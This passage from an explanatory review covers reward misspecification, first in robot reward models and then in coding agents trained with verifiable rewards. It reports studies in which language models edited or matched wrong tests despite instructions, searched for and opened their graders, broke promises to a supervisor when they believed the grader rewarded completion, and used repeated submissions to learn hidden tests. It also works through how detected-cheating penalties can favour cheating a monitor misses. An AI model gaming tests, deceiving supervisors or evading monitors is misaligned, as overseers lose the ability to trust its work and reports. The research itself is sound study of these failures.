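| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from the learned rewards, not from the training of the agents. In every task, the reward model gave a higher score to the agent trained on it than to the much more successful agent trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4, respectively.

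The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. The true reward doesn't depend on speed, but faster movement had accompanied slightly higher rewards in the comparison data. A small error like this can have a large effect once an agent exploits it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for each unit of average speed, and speeds in the data differ by at most ten units. Speed then changes a score by at most 0.1, which gives the faster of two otherwise equal attempts at most a 52.5 percent chance of being preferred. An agent that spins 500 units faster gains five points, which raises that chance to 99 percent.

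Nearly all the feeding attempts approached the person's mouth from the front, so the robot's reward model learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth. It therefore rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

### More data, larger networks and fewer features

More comparisons helped the feeding robot but did little for the other two. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, the success rate in feeding rose from 5.7 to 43.7 and then to 60.3 percent, but it never exceeded 10 percent in Reacher or 1.3 percent in scratching. The comparison counts overstate how much the variety of the data increased, because the researchers compared every possible pair of attempts, and the number of attempts grew only from 40 to 324.

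In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the agent's own latest attempts to teach the reward model that spinning or reaching behind the head is bad. The agents still performed poorly after 50 rounds of adding ten new attempts and updating both the reward model and the agent.

Larger reward models did not reliably help either. Only the feeding task with the most data improved steadily as the network grew. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on behaviour like that in the training data, but worse on the behaviour the agents learned.

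Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input was more effective. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. The agent did better as the researchers removed more of the irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds. The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons improved only slightly, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the benefit. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant features did not help, because the main mistake involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

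In the scratching task, the reward model already received the positions and forces needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch. Performance still rose sharply when the researchers added a single feature that indicated this directly. Here too, re-encoding the input helped without adding information.

An image usually contains many more irrelevant features than a list of measurements. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested reward models in four tasks where the larger of two cubes was the right one to move and always had the same colour in training. When they swapped the colours, reward models that received each cube's size, colour and position chose the better attempt 81 percent of the time on average. Reward models that received images chose it only 32 percent of the time, so they usually preferred the wrong cube. The two groups also had different amounts and kinds of comparison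 data, so the images may not explain the whole gap.

To fix this, they ask people to give a reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and train the reward model to base its prediction on the part of its internal representation that matches the reason. With images from all four tasks, this raised accuracy to at least 96 percent on each task.

### What the reward model needs and what the agent needs

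Tien and colleagues also tested inputs that omit information the goal depends on. In the feeding task, they removed information about the food, such as how much had reached the person's mouth or fallen on the floor.

| Reward | Information about the food | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Included | 97.3% |
| Learned | Missing | 4.0% |
| True | Missing from the agent's input | 99.0% |

The learned reward did better here with full information than in the main experiment, so the settings evidently differed. Removing the information still had a very large effect. Without information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward fed the person successfully without observing the food, because it could learn from the reward during training which movements worked.

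The reward model therefore needs to observe what the goal depends on, while the agent needs to observe what it needs to choose its actions. These can be quite different. For example, joint angles are irrelevant to whether the Reacher arm has touched its target, but they help the agent work out how to reach it.

The same distinction applies to spurious cues. The learned reward depends on the reward model's observation, φ_R(s), while the policy depends on the agent's observation, φ_A(s). In the water tasks, if the glass were hidden only from the agent, still water would still be rewarded, and the agent could collect that reward by never moving. This requires no observation, like always going right in CoinRun. Hiding the glass from the reward model would remove the direct reward for still water, but the model also receives the agent's actions and might use them to detect when the agent is standing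 still. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti did not test either change.

An agent can still learn a proxy goal after the reward model's input is corrected, since the CoinRun agents learned one from a correct reward.

Designers also have to decide which features to remove. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) used a language model to make this decision when training reward models on demonstrations of a robot carrying a mug. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model listed which of 19 measurements mattered. The researchers then either deleted the others by setting them to zero, or kept them and penalised the reward model if small changes to them affected its output. Both methods helped when the list was correct. When the language model made mistakes, deletion did poorly, while the penalty still improved on a reward model that received only the instruction.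 Deletion is riskier because the reward model cannot use a feature it needs once that feature has been deleted.

### Resetting the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed only what the reward model observed. The study trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, an existing reward model that scores attempts from images and an instruction. Robometer gave nearly the same average score for opening the upper drawer (0.61) as for opening the middle one (0.64), while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

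To correct this, the researchers copied the simulator's state after each attempt and returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position. They then rendered new images for Robometer, so an open upper drawer appeared as it had at the start. They did not change the agent's own observations or Robometer's weights. The table shows how training changed the share of each outcome, in percentage points.

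| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes. Ordinary Robometer training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent, while training with images re-rendered with the objects reset reduced it to zero. When the researchers re-rendered the images without resetting the objects, the problem remained in both tasks, so resetting the objects made the difference.

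The policies trained in simulation with re-rendered images also worked better on a real arm. Their wrong-drawer rate was 10.8 percent, compared with 24.2 percent after ordinary Robometer training, and success rates were similar. Re-rendering requires a simulator in which the designers can move objects back, and an instruction that identifies the relevant objects.

Standard checks could easily have missed the original fault, because Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure about 85 percent of the time. It ranked a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only about 54 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues recommend scoring the untrained agent's attempts and checking whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. This check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies.

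Resetting the other objects also hides any damage the robot does to them. If the robot knocked over a vase while opening the right drawer, the vase would be upright again in the images Robometer scored. The reward model would lack information that the goal depends on, like the one that could not observe the spilled food.

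## Coding agents that can see the tests that grade them

Engineers can score a solution to a programming task without a learned reward model, because a computer can run the finished program and check its answers. AI companies train language models this way on large numbers of tasks, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model receives a description of the task and often a folder of existing code. It opens files, writes code and runs commands, and the results become part of its observations. When it submits its work, a program called the *grader* runs tests and turns the outcome into a reward. The reward can have several parts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a simplified coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score.

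"Make the tests pass" is a proxy for "write the program asked for". The description of a sorting program covers every possible list, while the tests check only a few, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The two goals lead to the same actions if the tests are correct and thorough and the model cannot interfere with them. If cheating earns reward in training, a model that learns to cheat has learned what it was rewarded for, like the *Kangaroo* agents that punched monkeys. But a model could also learn to aim at the tests even if cheating never earns reward, which would be closer to the CoinRun case.

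A coding agent also controls much of its own input. Even when the designers leave the tests in the folder, the agent sees their contents only if it opens them.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

On an ordinary task, a passing program does not show which of the two goals the model was pursuing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the goals by altering tests to contradict the written instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For multiples of 3 between 10 and 20, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3, so a correct program fails.

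The researchers altered 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which the task is to repair real software projects. Each task has a "one-off" version, in which one expected answer is wrong, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests contradict each other. A language model wrote the alterations. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original repair or with no repair.

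They tested eight models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1; and Qwen3-Coder. By default, the models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The models were instructed to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that a model passes.

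GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, so they did not cheat only when the programming was too hard for them.

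A model that passes always violates the instructions, but passing does not always show that it meant to. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 matched a wrong test and said it was keeping the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

Hiding the tests cut cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well for models that used other methods, such as GPT-5 and o3.

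Hiding the tests was bound to have a large effect. The original and altered versions of a task have the same description and code, so a model that sees neither the tests nor any message revealing their contents cannot tell that one version requires a wrong answer. Most of the few programs that still passed seem to have been written to handle a wide range of unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered honest performance, which is understandable because tests often specify details that the description leaves out, such as the wording of an error message.

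Other changes reduced cheating while leaving the tests in view.

| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
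| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

Instructions are part of the observation too. On the puzzles, their wording greatly affected how much GPT-5 cheated but did not significantly change its honest performance. The option to call for a person gives the model another action, and it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

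### Blocking cheating without changing the goal

All these results come from models that had already been trained. Hiding the tests changed what the models could do but not their weights, so it could not change the goals they had learned. A model whose only goal is to pass the tests should still write a correct program when it cannot see them, because that is its best chance of passing. If the tests become visible again, it can go back to cheating. Hiding tests from such a model is still worthwhile because it prevents bad code, but a cheating rate near zero while the tests are hidden is weak evidence about the model's goal.

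Hiding tests during training could change how a model behaves even when it can see tests later, because it changes which behaviour earns reward. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the tests in its folder and one without, and then give both impossible tasks with the tests in view. If the copy trained without visible tests cheated less, hiding them would have reduced its tendency to cheat, not just its opportunities.

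Even this result would have two explanations. The copy might care less about passing tests, or it might just have had less practice at cheating. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) separates training that changes a model's motivations from training that changes its actions. In its framework, reward strengthens both a behaviour and the motivation behind it, so a model that writes honest code because it expects hidden tests is also rewarded for caring about tests. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that notices a way to cheat and passes it up only because a grader would probably catch it. The model behaves as intended, but might cheat if it thought no grader was checking.

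Punishing cheating that a monitor detects can fail in a related way. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating in records of SWE-bench attempts, it caught 57 to 65 percent of cases. Suppose the monitor catches 65 percent, and training gives no reward for detected cheating and full reward for undetected cheating. A model that can always cheat then earns the reward 35 percent of the time by cheating. Training favours cheating on any task the model solves honestly less than 35 percent of the time, and it favours cheating that the monitor misses.

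### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested OpenAI's o3 for it by changing what the model believed the grader rewarded and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

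They trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and the model's users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If R is how often a copy writes code in style f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

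A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models told about one party's preference often attributed it to the others too.

The researchers tested models from four stages of a single training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. When neither party was the grader, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little.

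In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
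|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test that gave it this impression would have made training appear to improve honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify reports.

The experiment that comes closest to varying access to tests during training used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained both on programming tasks whose tests they could edit, and both learned to cheat by editing them. Højmark and colleagues then applied their measure to one of the coding styles. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5 it was 15 points, compared with 2. The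 invented documents did not mention the cheating methods, so the training had affected more than those particular habits. But without a third version trained on the same tasks with protected tests, we cannot tell how much of the change came from access to the tests and how much from further reinforcement learning.

The o3 result comes from one training run. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

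### Working out what a hidden grader wants

If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, hiding the grader helps only if the model cannot work out what the grader rewards. Otherwise, what the grader rewards is a recoverable cue, meaning the agent can reconstruct it after designers remove it. The *Sonic* agents could recover the time only from what was on the screen. A language model can also draw on what it has learned about how programming tasks are usually graded, so it may need only enough context to recognise a programming task.

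There is good evidence that models reason about how they are graded and look for the grader. In one of the honesty tests, a late version of o3 reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and then broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for illustration, but they also measured how often such behaviour occurs. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts, and searched for the grader or opened it in up to a third. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, likewise reports that models look for a literal grader and reason about which graders a kind of task is likely to have.

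Some models infer that they are being graded without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than detection alone because it shows that the model was using the representation.

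A model can often guess that hidden tests exist and roughly what they check, but it would have little chance of guessing a specific detail, such as that a test requires 3 where the right answer is 2. This is why hiding the tests worked so well in ImpossibleBench. But repeated submissions can leak such details. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. Designers who want the tests to stay hidden therefore also have to limit the feedback on submissions.

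Models can also guess wrongly about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. A reward-seeker that guesses wrongly in training loses reward, which gives it a reason to get better at guessing.

### Varied training and strategies that work everywhere

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to make going right a losing strategy. No task can do the same to a reward-seeker, because the grader determines the reward, so doing what the grader rewards can never earn less than doing what the designers want. A reward-seeker that understands the grader scores as well as a model with the intended goal when the grader is correct, and higher when it is wrong. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that widening the range of training tasks would remove reward-seeking. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that training against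 bad behaviour may change only what a model believes is rewarded.

More variety in training might even make reward-seeking more likely, as *Physics of RL* argues using a toy model. In the toy model, enough variety makes reasoning about reward dominate, even if that reasoning is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

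Arguments about why traits spread in training have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This framework could help researchers test such arguments.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In a simplified form, the average level of a trait s changes in one round of training by

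Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄

where w is how strongly training reinforces each attempt, w̄ is its average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait also tend to be reinforced more. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, that training copies only those, and that a trait appears in 60 percent of successes and 40 percent of failures. The covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 0.5, so the trait rises from 50 to 60 percent in one round, whether or not it helped any attempt succeed. In the paper's experiment with a very simple policy, traits that accompanied reward spread and those that accompanied its absence declined, although the reward function stayed the same.

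A trick that works in only one environment is rewarded only there. If designers divide the same number of attempts among 100 environments, each such trick gets a hundredth of the practice, but working out what the grader rewards gets practice in all of them. Variety strengthens whatever the environments share, as in the simplified example from Song and colleagues, where the shared feature was the one the designers wanted the agent to use. Programming tasks share both "do what the user asked" and "do what the grader rewards", so variety can favour either goal over narrow tricks, but it doesn't favour one of these goals over the other.

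The o3 experiments do not test whether a variety of training environments encourages reward-seeking, because they compare stages of one run, and later stages had more training of every kind. A better test would train copies of a model for the same length of time, some on few programming environments and others on many, then measure how strongly each copy favors what its grader rewards. Hiding the tests from half of the copies in each group could also show whether seeing them in training affects a model's reward-seeking as well as its opportunities to cheat.
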